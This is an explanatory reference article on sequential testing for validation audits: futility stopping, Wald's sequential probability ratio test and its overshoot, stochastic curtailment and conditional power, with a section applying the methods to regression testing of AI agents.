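# Futility stopping in sequential validation audits

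## A validation audit as a sequential test

A validation audit tests a model on items with known, trusted answers, one item or batch at a time, to decide whether the model is good enough for a stated use. The model may be a simulation of a hospital, a program that reads X-rays or a language model that answers customers' questions. The auditor counts the mistakes and gives a verdict. Each item takes resources such as an expert's time or an hour of computing, so auditors would rather not run more items than they need to reach a verdict. They may stop early because the model is plainly good, or they may stop for futility, the statisticians' term for stopping because the model has become unlikely to pass. Most of the theory comes from factory inspection and drug trials, and people who test AI systems now use it too.

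The verdict always concerns a particular use. Sargent, Goldsman and Yaacoub (2016), in *A Tutorial on the Operational Validation of Simulation Models*, define validation as showing that a model is accurate enough for its intended application, so a model may be valid under one set of conditions and invalid under another. They say developers should set the acceptable range of accuracy before they start building the model, or very soon afterwards. The verdict may come from the model's users or an independent third party, but it often comes from the developers, who presumably want the model to pass.

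### The claim under test and the two ways to be wrong

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the tester tries to refute. In a certifying audit, the null hypothesis is that the model is not good enough. Certifying the model means rejecting that claim, so a model with little data behind it stays uncertified.

The auditor can make two kinds of error. A false certification, or type I error, is certifying a model that is not good enough, and its rate is called alpha. A false failure, or type II error, is failing to certify a model that is good enough, and its rate is called beta. Power is one minus beta, the probability that the auditor certifies a model that is good enough.

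In our running example, a 10% error rate is too high for the intended use, and 5% is comfortably good enough. The auditor sets alpha at 0.05, so that a model with a 10% error rate is certified at most one time in twenty, and beta at 0.10, so that a model with a 5% error rate is denied a certificate at most one time in ten. The 5% rate is the design alternative, the error rate at which the auditor plans for 90% power.

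Model error rates between 5% and 10% make up the indifference zone, where the auditor promises neither of the audit's own error rates. The zone has to include some acceptable models, such as one with a 7% error rate, because the audit can't reliably pass every model below the 10% limit while reliably failing those at it. A model exactly at the limit either gets a certificate or fails, so the two probabilities sum to one, and a slightly better model has almost the same probabilities. If the audit certifies the model at the limit 5% of the time, it fails the slightly better one about 95% of the time. Testing more items narrows the zone, but no finite number eliminates it.

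In simulation validation, the chance of rejecting a valid model is called the model builder's risk, and the chance of accepting an invalid one is called the model user's risk. *Use of the Interval Statistical Procedure for Simulation Model Validation* (Sargent, Goldsman and Yaacoub, 2015) takes these terms from a 1981 paper by Balci and Sargent. In the running audit, the user's risk is alpha, set at 0.05, and the builder's risk is beta, set at 0.10. Some audits, including the 2015 paper's, take "the model is good" as the null hypothesis and look for evidence against it, so alpha becomes the builder's risk and beta the user's risk. The terms "builder's risk" and "user's risk" are safer to use because their meanings don't depend on the choice of null hypothesis.

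Sargent and colleagues regard the user's risk as the one to keep especially small. This is hard at the edge of the acceptable range. In their example, a model of a single-server queue, the user's risk there is 0.60 even when they accept a builder's risk of 0.40. Factory inspectors use a similar pair, the producer's risk and the consumer's risk, and *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives their standard values as 0.05 and 0.10. The running audit reverses these values, setting the builder's risk at 0.10 and the user's risk at 0.05, on the view that using a bad model is worse than rejecting a good one.

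### How many items the audit needs

Suppose first that the auditor picks a number of items, n, runs all of them and counts the errors once. If the auditor draws the items at random and the errors are independent, the observed error rate is roughly normal, with mean equal to the true rate p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n). The auditor certifies if the observed rate is at or below a threshold c, and the two promises determine c and n.

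For a model with 10% errors the square root of p(1 − p) is 0.300. A normal variable falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean 5% of the time, so

c = 0.10 − 1.645 × 0.300/√n.

For a model with 5% errors the square root of p(1 − p) is 0.218. To land at or below c 90% of the time, the model's mean has to sit 1.282 standard deviations under c:

c = 0.05 + 1.282 × 0.218/√n.

Setting the two expressions equal gives √n = (1.645 × 0.300 + 1.282 × 0.218)/0.05 ≈ 15.46, so n ≈ 239. This is the one-sided formula in *Sample sizes required*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the two error rates, so smaller gaps require larger samples. The handbook's example has the same alpha and beta but a gap of ten points, from 10% to 20% defective, and needs only 102 items.

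With 239 items the threshold c comes to 6.8%, which means certifying at 16 errors or fewer. NIST also gives an optional continuity correction, which would add 1/0.05 = 20 items. An exact binomial calculation suggests that the running audit can do without it. At 16 errors or fewer in 239, a model with 10% errors passes 4.95% of the time and a model with 5% errors passes 90.7% of the time, so both promises hold. The same calculation, rounded, shows what happens in between:

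| True error rate | Chance of a certificate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 91% |
| 6% | 73% |
| 7% | 49% |
| 8% | 27% |
| 9% | 13% |
| 10% | 5% |

For a model with 7% errors the audit is close to a coin toss.

### Why looking early certifies bad models

These figures hold only if the auditor judges the count once, at item 239. That takes some discipline, because the results come in one at a time. The lecture notes *Early Stopping* give reasons to stop sooner, since observations may be expensive, time costs money, and the answer may be clear long before the end. An auditor might therefore apply the usual 5% test after 120 items, certify the model if it passes, and continue if it does not.

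A model whose true error rate is exactly 10% has about a 5% chance of passing by luck at the halfway look. If it doesn't pass then, it gets another chance at item 239. The two looks share half their data and so tend to agree, which makes the total chance of passing less than 10%. By the normal approximation it is about 8%, so the extra look raises the false certification rate by more than half.

Each further look raises the risk of passing a bad model. The model's running error rate fluctuates, and an auditor who stops the first time it looks good never sees the items that would have pulled it back up. In 1969, Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and another colleague calculated this effect for an ordinary 5% significance test. Their results, repeated in the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*, show that five evenly spaced looks give a false positive 14.2% of the time, 100 looks 37.4% and 1,000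 looks 53.0%. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) recounts McPherson's two-page note to doctors, which showed that ten looks raise the 5% rate to nearly 20% and that a stricter threshold of 1.07% at every look brings it back to 5%.

AI leaderboards have the same problem. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models on 2,000 items and checked the ranking 200 times, using standard methods at a nominal 5% level. At least one false statement about the ranking occurred in 30% of runs with one common test and in 51% with another. With a single planned look, the rates were 3.3% and 3.6%, so the repeated looks caused the extra errors. Their own procedure erred in 1.6% of runs under the same 200 looks. It uses e-processes, which are running measures of evidence whose expected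 value never exceeds one if the null hypothesis is true, no matter when one stops. Ranking six models is harder than certifying one, so the exact percentages do not carry over to the running audit, but repeated looks inflate the error rate there too.

An auditor may therefore look at the results as often as the budget allows, provided the certification threshold accounts for the repeated looks. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten AI benchmarks, likewise requires a valid sequential rule for early stopping.

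### Three ways to end without a certificate

So far the auditor has stopped early only when the evidence was strong enough to certify. An audit can also end without a certificate, and "not certified" may mean different things.

The auditor may have evidence that the model is not good enough. If the model in the running audit makes 40 errors in 239 items, its observed error rate is nearly 17%. A model with a true error rate of 10% would do that badly about one time in a thousand, so the auditor can say with some confidence that the model is worse than the standard.

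The auditor may instead have only a forecast that certification is unlikely. Suppose the model makes 14 errors in its first 100 items. To finish with 16 or fewer, it can make at most 2 errors in the remaining 139, and even a model with a true error rate of 5% would do so less than 3% of the time. This probability that the finished test would certify the model, given the data so far and an assumed true performance, is called conditional power. But the evidence that the model falls short of the standard is weak, since a model with a true error rate of exactly 10% makes 14 or more errors in 100 items about 12% of the time. A futility bound is the threshold at which the auditor stops on such a forecast. The forecast becomes a certainty at the seventeenth error, when the model can no longer be certified however it does on the remaining items.

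Finally, the audit may reach its cap, the largest number of items or trials that the auditor will run. In the fixed plan the cap is 239. A model that reaches it with 20 errors, or 8.4%, has not earned a certificate, but the result doesn't show that its true error rate is 10% or more.

Writers on the subject do not always distinguish evidence from forecasts. *Sequential Analysis* uses "futility" both for rejecting the smallest effect of interest, which is a finding, and for stopping because a significant result has become very improbable, which is a prediction. An auditor who stops on a forecast alone, or at the cap, can usually report only an inconclusive result, with no evidence either that the model is good enough or that it is not.

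How often an audit ends without a verdict depends on the stopping rule. Kazin (2026), in *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals*, separates the stopping rule, which ends data collection, from the decision rule, which turns the data into a verdict. Kazin simulated a fair coin, counting any coin within five percentage points of fair as fair. Stopping as soon as the estimate was precise enough left 62% of experiments inconclusive. Waiting for a clear verdict as well left 2% inconclusive and took a median of about 5% more tosses. Neither rule led to a false verdict of unfair. This result covers one setting and assumes the budget allows sampling past the precision target. An auditor close to the cap on items may not be able to sample that far, and must then either find more items or, as Kazin suggests for inconclusive cases, weigh the risk of acting without a verdict.

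### What giving up does to the two error rates

Stopping early on good results raises the false certification rate unless the auditor tightens the threshold, but stopping early on poor results, known as futility stopping, does not. If the certification threshold is unchanged, any sequence of results that leads to certification with futility stopping would also lead to it without. Futility stopping can therefore only remove certifications, so it cannot raise the false certification rate. The only harm is that it can deny certification to good models that would have passed.

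The argument needs no normal approximation, and it holds whatever the auditor's reason for stopping, including a formula, a hunch or a lack of money. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, make the same point for tests in general and class the errors that futility stopping causes as lost power. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) likewise states that a futility stop can never increase the type I error but may reduce the power. In simulation validation, this means that stopping early for futility can raise the builder's risk but never the user's.

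The proof does not address how much futility stopping raises the builder's risk. An auditor who stopped at the first error would hardly ever certify a bad model, but a model with a 5% error rate would have to answer 239 items in a row correctly, and its chance of doing so is about five in a million. Suppose instead that the auditor checks once, at item 100, and stops if there are 14 or more errors. A model with a 15% error rate is stopped at that check about 65% of the time, which saves 139 items. About one in 100,000 models with a true error rate of 5% loses a certificate it would have earned.

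The condition about the threshold is easy to break, because a futility rule lowers false certification a little below 5% and auditors may be tempted to use that slack to make the certificate easier to get. According to *Clinical trials with interim analyses* (2024), anyone who loosens the final threshold of a drug trial in this way has to obey the futility rule, because the error guarantee now depends on it. Statisticians call a futility bound binding if the guarantee depends on obeying it, and non-binding if the guarantee holds either way.

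The proof also covers only one audit. If an auditor abandons a model at item 100 and then starts again on fresh items with the same threshold, a bad model gets a second chance to be certified.

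## Wald's test with two stopping boundaries, from wartime inspection to AI agents

The 239-item audit has one decision point, at the end, unless the auditor adds an earlier one. In the 1940s the mathematician Abraham Wald designed the sequential probability ratio test, which evaluates the evidence after every item and has two stopping boundaries, one for certifying and one for giving up.

### A Navy captain's complaint

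During the Second World War, Wald advised the Statistical Research Group, a Columbia University team working for the US military. Its members included the economist Milton Friedman, and W. Allen Wallis directed its research. The Navy wanted to know which of two projectile designs was better. QuantEcon's online economics lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* quotes Friedman's account of the standard plan. The Navy would fire, say, 1,000 pairs of rounds, then call design A superior if it won more than 53% of them and design B superior if A won fewer than 47%.

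Captain Garret Schuyler told Wallis that such a plan could be wasteful. A seasoned ordnance officer might see after a few hundred or a few thousand rounds that nobody needed to finish the experiment, because the new design was either "obviously inferior" or better than anyone had hoped.

Friedman and Wallis suspected that a test built to stop early could be more efficient on average than a fixed-length one, even if it was less efficient when it ran to full length. They doubted that they could work out the theory, so they took the idea to Wald. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) quotes Wallis's recollection that Wald was noncommittal at the first meeting. Wald phoned the next day to say that such tests might exist but would probably be less powerful than existing ones. A day later he phoned again to say that they did exist, were more powerful, and that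 he could explain how to make them. Wald published the theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

Schuyler had complained about wasting rounds on bad designs as well as on good ones. Wald's lower boundary addresses the bad ones by letting the tester abandon a design that is performing poorly, while limiting how often a good design is abandoned. It was the first futility bound in the tradition that this reference follows.

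### The running score and its thresholds

The test compares two exact claims about the model, which in the running audit are that its error rate is 10% and that it is 5%. After each item, the auditor divides the probability of the result under the second claim by its probability under the first. A correct answer gives 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056, and an error gives 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. The product of these ratios over all the items so far is the likelihood ratio.

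Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying ratios, so the auditor keeps a score that starts at zero, rises by 0.054 for every correct answer and falls by 0.693 for every error. One error cancels nearly 13 correct answers. The auditor certifies the model if the score reaches an upper threshold, gives up if it drops to a lower one, and otherwise runs another item.

Wald found the thresholds with a short argument. Call the upper threshold A, as a likelihood ratio. Every sequence of answers that ends in a certificate has a ratio of at least A, so it is at least A times as probable for a model with 5% errors as for one with 10%. Adding up all such sequences gives the same relation between the total probabilities of a certificate. The auditor wants those totals to be 0.90 and 0.05, so A can be at most 0.90/0.05 = 18. The same argument for the lower threshold, B, says that it must be at least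 0.10/0.95 = 0.105. Wald recommended using these limits as the thresholds themselves. In general terms,

A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α).

Their logarithms are 2.89 and −2.25, and these are the thresholds for the score.

The auditor can certify a model after 54 items at the earliest, if every answer is correct. Abandoning a model takes at least four errors, and four are enough only if they all come within the first 13 items. By item 100, the auditor has certified any model with three errors or fewer and abandoned any with 11 or more, and continues testing the rest.

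Eleven errors in 100 items is weak evidence against the model. If its true error rate were 5%, it would still have about a 30% chance of passing the fixed 239-item plan. The auditor stops anyway because the results are about 17 times as probable at a 10% error rate as at 5%. They fit an error rate of 9% or 11% just as well, so the auditor can conclude that the model's error rate is probably above 5%, but not that it is above 10%.

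When the score reaches the lower boundary, the chance of eventual certification depends on the model's true error rate. A model with a 10% error rate whose score has fallen to −2.25 has less than a 0.6% chance of ever reaching 2.89. A model with a 5% error rate would certainly reach 2.89 eventually if testing continued, because its score rises on average, but this could take a long time. Stopping at the lower boundary avoids that wait but wrongly fails 10% of models with a 5% error rate.

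### How many items the test takes

The number of items varies from run to run, but we can approximate its average because the average final score equals the average change per item multiplied by the average number of items. For a model with 5% errors, the score rises by an average of 0.0167 per item. It ends near 2.89 in 90% of runs and near −2.25 in the other 10%, for an average of 2.38. Dividing 2.38 by 0.0167 gives an average of about 142 items.

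For a model with 10% errors, the score falls by 0.0207 per item and ends at −1.99 on average, so the audit takes about 97 items. The fixed plan takes 239 in both cases. Audits are even shorter for models with error rates further outside the range between the two tested rates. By the same approximation, an audit takes about 39 items for a model with 15% errors and about 74 for one with 2%.

The test is slow when the true error rate lies inside the indifference zone. At an error rate of 7.2%, the score does not rise or fall on average, so it reaches a threshold only by chance. The average length is then the product of the distances to the two thresholds, 2.89 × 2.25, divided by the average squared change per item, 0.0375. This is about 174 items, still fewer than 239.

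These are averages. Wald proved that the test ends with probability one, but a single run has no maximum length. At 7.2%, roughly a quarter of runs go past item 239 and about one in twenty go past item 500. An auditor with a budget for 239 items would lose the test's guarantees by simply stopping there, so the cap has to be part of the test's design.

### What the optimality theorem covers

Wald conjectured that no other test with equally low error rates could use fewer items on average than a sequential probability ratio test, and he and Wolfowitz proved it in 1948. If another test of the same two claims has both error rates no higher, it needs at least as many items on average, whichever claim is true.

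According to QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem*, the proof uses Bayesian decision theory. Suppose the auditor has starting odds that the model is good, and incurs a fixed loss for every item and a larger loss for a wrong verdict. The odds after any number of items are the starting odds times the likelihood ratio, and the decision depends on nothing else about the past. The best policy is to stop when the odds are high enough or low enough, which amounts to setting two thresholds on the likelihood ratio.

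It is unusual for one procedure to be best under two different true error rates, but the theorem covers only rates of exactly 5% and exactly 10% in the running audit. It does not cover 7%, for example, and there is no reason to expect a real model's error rate to be exactly 5% or 10%.

The omission can matter when the auditor wants a very low risk of a wrong verdict. Suppose the auditor allows a one-in-a-thousand risk of false certification and the same risk of false failure. A fixed plan then needs about 1,025 items. If the true error rate is 7.2%, Wald's test needs about 1,270 on average, so it would be better to fix the number in advance. The running audit allows higher risks, and there Wald's test needs fewer items on average than a fixed plan throughout the zone.

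### Overshoot

The calculations so far assume that the score lands exactly on a threshold when the audit ends, but in practice it jumps past. Statisticians call this excess "overshoot", and its size depends on how much evidence a single item can provide.

Nearly all the overshoot in the running audit occurs at the lower threshold. The score crosses the upper threshold on a correct answer, so it can overshoot by at most 0.054, but it crosses the lower one on an error, which can carry it up to 0.693 too far. An approximation that allows for this puts the false certification rate at about 5%, as planned, but the false failure rate at about 8% instead of 10%. The audit therefore tolerates slightly more poor results than the auditor intended, and it takes longer, averaging about 150 items at a 5% error rate, 110 at 10% and 195 at 7.2%. Raising the lower threshold from −2.25 to about −2.0 would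 bring the false failure rate back up to 10% and reduce the averages at 5% and 10% error rates to roughly 142 and 97 items.

Overshoot is much larger when each observation is very informative. QuantEcon simulated 20,000 runs of the test on two distributions so different that the test needed only 1.59 observations on average. With targets of 5% and 10%, the actual error rates were 1.2% and 2.2%. The test was much stricter than intended, and a looser one could have stopped sooner.

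Wald knew that the thresholds were approximate. He argued, in a passage quoted in the QuantEcon lecture, that they could not raise either error rate appreciably and that the only possible disadvantage was needing more observations. Lasse Fischer and Aaditya Ramdas, however, argue in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that the thresholds do not guarantee either of the error rates the tester asked for, or the smallest average sample for those rates.

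Wald's argument guarantees only weaker limits. The rate of false certification is at most α/(1 − β), the rate of false failure is at most β/(1 − α), and their sum is at most α + β. For the running audit, these limits are 5.6%, 10.5% and 15%. At most one of the two error rates can exceed its nominal level of 5% or 10%, and then only slightly. Wald was right for most practical purposes, but an auditor whose certificate states a 5% limit needs a test that guarantees it.

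One safe choice is to set the thresholds at 1/α and β, which are 20 and 0.10 in the running audit, or 3.00 and −2.30 for the score. If the model has a 10% error rate, the expected value of the likelihood ratio after the next item equals its current value. By Ville's inequality, the ratio, which is nonnegative and starts at one, then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The same reasoning applied to the inverse ratio limits the chance of a false failure to 10%. But these thresholds are further apart than Wald's, so the audit takes longer.

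### Certifying sooner by promising to stop

Fischer and Ramdas recover some of the lost items with a four-step method that changes the likelihood ratio but keeps the safe thresholds.

The auditor first removes the overshoot by recording any ratio above 20 as exactly 20. This changes no verdict, since the model gets its certificate either way. But if the model is bad, the expected next value of the recorded ratio is now slightly below its present value, which leaves the auditor some room to increase the ratio.

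The second step uses that room. Before seeing the next answer, the auditor chooses a boosting factor by which to multiply the next ratio. It is the largest number that brings the expected value back up to the present value. Suppose the ratio is 19.5. A correct answer would take it to 20.6, which the auditor records as 20, and an error would halve it to 9.75. With a 10% error rate, the expected value is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 9.75 = 18.98, about 0.5 below the present value. A boosting factor of 1.54 closes the gap. A correct answer still certifies the model, but an error now leaves the ratio at 15 instead of 9.75, so the model needs fewer correct answers to recover.

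The third step adds futility stopping. If the auditor commits to stopping when the ratio falls to some lower level, any value the ratio still has at that point is unused. The auditor can record it as zero and use the difference to raise the ratio more after a correct answer. Suppose the auditor will stop at 0.10 and the ratio is 0.15. An error would halve the ratio to 0.075 and end the audit. Because the auditor records that outcome as zero, a correct answer can multiply the ratio by 1/0.9 = 1.11 instead of 1.056. This adds 0.105 to the score, about twice the usual amount.

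This gain depends on the auditor keeping the promise to stop after the error. An auditor who took the larger increases and then continued would have used the same evidence twice, and the 5% limit on false certification would no longer hold. The futility bound is now binding. The auditor gives up the freedom to continue and in return regains some of the certificates lost by stopping for futility.

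In the last step, the auditor chooses the futility level so that false failures stay below 10%. They then run a second test, with the likelihood ratio inverted, to measure evidence against the claim that the model has a 5% error rate. The main audit stops for futility when this second test reaches 1/β = 10. The auditor truncates and boosts the second test in the same way as the main one, and computes the two boosting factors together before each item.

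Fischer and Ramdas prove that the boosted test controls both error rates and never stops later than the test with the safe thresholds. They can't prove that it never stops later than the test with Wald's own thresholds, which don't guarantee either error rate, but in their simulations with normally distributed data it used fewer observations than that test too. In the simpler case without a futility boundary, boosting saved between 3.4% and 11.8% of the observations, and it saved more when each observation carried more evidence.

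Boosting helps less at the upper boundary when an audit counts errors. When Fischer and Ramdas boosted a method for auditing elections, where each ballot is also a yes-or-no observation, they found only a small saving, because the ratio hardly overshoots the boundary. Yes-or-no data also cause a problem at the futility boundary. A slightly larger boost can suddenly lift the ratio after an error above the futility level, so the auditor may have to use a smaller boost and leave some of the allowance unused. The paper's remedy is to randomize. In its example, when an observation takes the ratio down to the futility level, the test still rejects the null hypothesis with probability one in ten. This is mathematically sound, but an auditor would struggle to explain to a hospital that its model's certificate had depended on a random draw.

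Simpler corrections than boosting are sometimes available. The statistician David Siegmund derived thresholds that allow for the average overshoot, much like the move from −2.25 to −2.0 above. In the paper's comparison on normal data, these thresholds needed fewer observations than boosting, sometimes substantially fewer, but their error guarantees are only approximate. If the number of items is capped, an auditor can often calculate the exact error rates for any pair of thresholds and choose a pair that meets the required rates. Boosting is most useful where neither approach works, for instance when the auditor's design alternative changes as the data come in.

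### Testing AI agents for regressions

Programmers who build AI agents face the same problem as Schuyler. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, often by calling other software, and it may succeed on one run and fail on the next with the same instructions. After each change to the instructions or the underlying model, the developer wants to know whether the agent has got worse, which is called a regression. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, puts the cost of a complex run at $5 to $15, so testing 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for every change.

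AgentAssay, Bhardwaj's software for such tests, includes Wald's test with three possible outcomes after each trial: pass, fail or continue. The null hypothesis is that the agent's success rate is at or above some level, and the alternative is that the rate has dropped by a stated margin. Bhardwaj's example uses rates of 90% and 80%, with alpha at 0.05 and beta at 0.10, so the thresholds are again 2.89 and −2.25. Here, though, a higher score is stronger evidence that the agent has got worse. Each successful trial subtracts 0.118 from the score and each failed trial adds 0.693. The agent fails the test if the score reaches 2.89 and passes if it drops to −2.25.

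AgentAssay reverses the null hypothesis, so alpha limits how often it fails good agents and beta limits how often it passes regressed ones. With alpha at 0.05 and beta at 0.10, the running audit is stricter about passing bad models, whereas AgentAssay is stricter about false alarms and may pass one regressed agent in ten.

A more serious consequence is that giving up and accepting the null hypothesis passes the agent, whereas giving up in the running audit can't lead to a false certificate. A developer who runs out of money halfway and treats "no evidence of a regression" as a pass raises the risk of releasing a bad agent. AgentAssay's third outcome protects against this, as long as the developer does not read "continue" as "pass".

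Bhardwaj states that the test holds both error rates to their targets, but AgentAssay uses Wald's approximate thresholds, which in this example allow error rates of up to 5.6% and 10.5%. For the same example, Bhardwaj reports an average of 52 trials for a sound agent and 34 for a regressed one, against 109 for a fixed test, but the paper's own formulas give about 54, 54 and 190. The 190 is too high a benchmark, because a one-sided fixed test of 90% against 80% needs only 102 trials, as in the NIST handbook's example. Compared with that, Wald's test saves a little under half the trials.

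Bhardwaj reports a larger saving in experiments that compared a fixed test of 100 trials with the sequential one on ten combinations of four language models and three kinds of task, repeating each comparison 25 times. The sequential test stopped after 22 trials every time, a saving of 78%, because every trial succeeded. With no failures, the score falls by the same amount at each step, so it always reaches the lower threshold at the same trial.

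The 78% saving therefore comes from agents that never fail. It is useful to a developer whose agent usually works, but it does not measure how often the test would catch a regression. Both tests had a measured power of zero because there was no drop in the success rate to detect. Bhardwaj planned experiments with deliberately damaged agents for a later version of the paper.

AgentAssay can also compare how an agent reaches its answer, such as which tools it calls, how many steps it takes and what the run costs. With about 20 trials, this comparison detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time. But the agents succeeded on every trial, so the changes had not affected the results. A developer may well want to know about them, though they do not show whether the agent is still good enough.

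To reduce testing further, Bhardwaj proposes starting the score for a new version of the agent where the evidence from an earlier version left it. According to the paper, the error rates hold if the two versions' success rates differ by no more than half the margin. But the developer is running the test to find out whether the success rate has changed. In the example of 90% against 80%, an earlier version that succeeded 20 times in a row gives its successor a starting score of −2.36. That is already below −2.25, so the new version would pass without being run.

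## Cutting a fixed-size benchmark test short by predicting its verdict

Wald's test replaces the 239-item plan with a different test. Sometimes the auditor has to keep the plan, perhaps because the benchmark has a fixed number of items or a published protocol specifies the pass mark. The auditor can still use fewer items by predicting the full test's verdict partway through.

### When the verdict is already certain

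A model passes the running audit if it makes 16 errors or fewer on 239 items. No other pass mark works at this size. If the auditor allowed 17 errors, a model with a 10% error rate would pass 7.9% of the time. If the auditor allowed only 15, a model with a 5% error rate would fail 14.6% of the time. The test can't be even one item shorter, because with 238 items and a pass mark of 16 the false certification rate would be 5.2%.

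A model's seventeenth error guarantees that it will fail, so an auditor who stops there gives every model the same verdict it would have received after all 239 items. The false certification rate therefore stays at 4.95% and the false failure rate at 9.3%. This method is called deterministic curtailment. *Optimal curtailed designs for single arm phase II clinical trials* (2019), a paper on small drug trials that count patients who respond, calls it "non-stochastic curtailment".

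The saving depends on the model's error rate. At a 15% error rate, 17 errors take an average of 17/0.15, or about 113, items to accumulate. At 10% the audit averages 169 items, and at 5% it averages 237, so the auditor saves almost nothing on a good model. Certifying early on the same principle adds little, because the certificate is safe only after 223 correct answers, which leaves at most 16 items to skip.

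The order of the items doesn't affect the verdict. If all the hard questions come first, the seventeenth error arrives sooner, but the model would have failed anyway. Stopping early does leave the auditor without a full count of errors. If the seventeenth error comes at item 100, the obvious estimate of 17% is too high on average, because the auditor chose to stop on an error. Leaving out that last item and its error corrects the bias and gives an estimate of 16/99, or 16.2%.

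### When the verdict is only likely

Suppose the model has made 16 errors by item 120. It can still pass, but only by answering the other 119 items correctly, and a model with a 5% error rate would do that about twice in a thousand tries. Few auditors would run those items. Lan, Simon and Halperin (1982), in *Stochastically curtailed tests in long-term clinical trials*, proposed stopping when the final verdict is very probable but not certain, a method called stochastic curtailment.

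The rule depends on conditional power, the chance of an eventual certificate at an assumed true error rate p. After n items with s errors, the model can afford 16 − s more errors in the remaining m = 239 − n items. So

conditional power = Σ C(m, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to 16 − s,

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to place k errors among m items. With 12 errors in the first 100 items and p set at 5%, the sum is 17%.

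Drug trials usually work with a standard score z, the estimated benefit divided by its standard error. For these, Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues (2025), in *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, give the normal version:

conditional power = Φ((z√t + θ(1 − t) − 1.96)/√(1 − t)).

Here t is the fraction of the data already collected, θ is the score expected at the end under the assumed effect, 1.96 is the score needed for success, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

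A futility rule stops the audit when the chance of final failure, which is one minus conditional power, reaches a limit, gamma. The auditor computes this chance assuming the design alternative is true. With gamma at 0.80, the example audit stops at 10 errors by item 50, 12 by item 100, 14 by item 150 or 16 by item 200. The auditor can list these error limits before the audit begins and then only has to count errors.

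The SAS manual page *The SEQTEST Procedure* recommends gamma values of 0.8 and 0.9 for its futility rule. The rule is easy to misapply because, as worded, it stops a test when conditional power under the alternative is below gamma. With gamma at 0.8, that would end an audit that still had a 79% chance of success under the alternative. The threshold for conditional power should be one minus gamma, or 0.2 in this case.

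### Why false failures cannot exceed beta over gamma

Stopping a test when failure is likely will sometimes deny a certificate to a model that would have recovered and passed. Lan and colleagues gave a short proof that this can't happen often.

Suppose the model's true error rate is 5%. Let F be the probability that the model will fail the full test, given its answers so far. Before the first item, F equals beta. F rises with each error, falls with each correct answer, and ends at 1 if the model fails or 0 if it passes. The auditor stops the first time F reaches gamma.

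Let R be the probability that F ever reaches gamma. Every model that fails the full test is included in R, because F ends at 1 for those models. R is therefore the false failure rate of the shortened audit. When F reaches gamma, the model has at least a gamma chance of failing the full test, so the probability of failing the full test is at least gamma times R. But that probability is beta. Hence

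R ≤ beta/gamma.

With beta at 0.10 and gamma at 0.80, the type II error rate is at most 0.125, so an auditor who planned for 90% power keeps at least 87.5%. This limit holds however often the auditor looks at the results, even after every item. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues add that with a typical number of looks, the error rate stays very close to 0.10.

The 239-item plan has an actual beta of 9.3%, so the limit on beta at gamma 0.80 is 11.6%, which exceeds the promised maximum of 10%. Raising gamma to 0.94 lowers the limit to 9.9% without adding items. At item 100, that means stopping at 14 errors instead of 12. The auditor can instead keep the lower gamma and enlarge the plan. *Optimal curtailed designs for single arm phase II clinical trials* searches for the best combination of sample size and pass mark with early stops included from the start, instead of adding them to a finished design.

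A model with 12 errors at item 100 has 139 items to go, but deterministic curtailment would have ended the audit at the seventeenth error anyway. At a 10% error rate, the next five errors take about 50 items on average, so the forecast saves roughly 50 items.

The forecast is valid only if the items come in random order, which deterministic curtailment does not require. If a benchmark puts its hardest questions first, a model with a 5% error rate overall may make 12 errors in the first 100 items and hardly any afterwards. The limit of beta over gamma would then not apply.

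The pass mark has not changed, so the bound is non-binding and an auditor who reaches it may continue. *Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment* (2026) reports the same for a newer family of yes-or-no trials, in which researchers may ignore a futility signal without losing control of either error rate.

### Three guesses about the remaining items

Everything so far assumes that the model will make errors at a 5% rate on the remaining items. That rate is the design alternative, and by item 100 it may look too optimistic. The obvious substitute is the error rate observed so far. A third option is predictive power, which averages conditional power over all the error rates the model might have, weighted by how plausible each one is.

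To get the weights, the auditor starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes their beliefs before the audit, and updates it with the results so far. *Bayesian Sequential Monitoring of Single-Arm Trials* (Sambucini, 2021) sets out the standard calculation for yes-or-no data. If the prior is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, then after s errors in n items it becomes a beta with parameters a + s and b + n − s. The number of errors still to come follows a beta-binomial distribution, and the auditor adds up its probabilities for 0 to 16 − s errors.

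Suppose the model in the running audit has made 9 errors in 100 items, so it can make at most 7 more in the remaining 139 and still get a certificate. The auditor stops the test if the chance of a certificate is 20% or less.

| Assumption about the remaining items | Chance of a certificate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Design alternative: 5% errors | 61% | Continue |
| Current estimate: 9% errors | 6% | Stop |
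| Prior that treats all error rates as equally likely | 12% | Stop |
| Prior centred on 5%, worth 20 items of data | 20.2% | Continue |

On the same data, the two priors give forecasts that differ by a factor of ten and fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The priors differ by a belief that has the same weight as 20 imaginary items with one error.

The design alternative is the hardest to believe, since a model with a 5% error rate makes 9 or more errors in 100 items only about 6% of the time. In *Conditional power and friends*, Kunzmann, Grayling and colleagues (2022) compared the three methods as estimates of the true conditional power, using a planned trial of 79 patients with an interim look after 26. The design alternative did best when the treatment worked at least as well as planned, but quickly became less accurate when the effect was small. The current estimate was the most volatile,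 and Kunzmann and colleagues repeat an old criticism that it uses the interim result twice, once as data and once to forecast the remaining results. They consider predictive power the natural choice for monitoring a trial.

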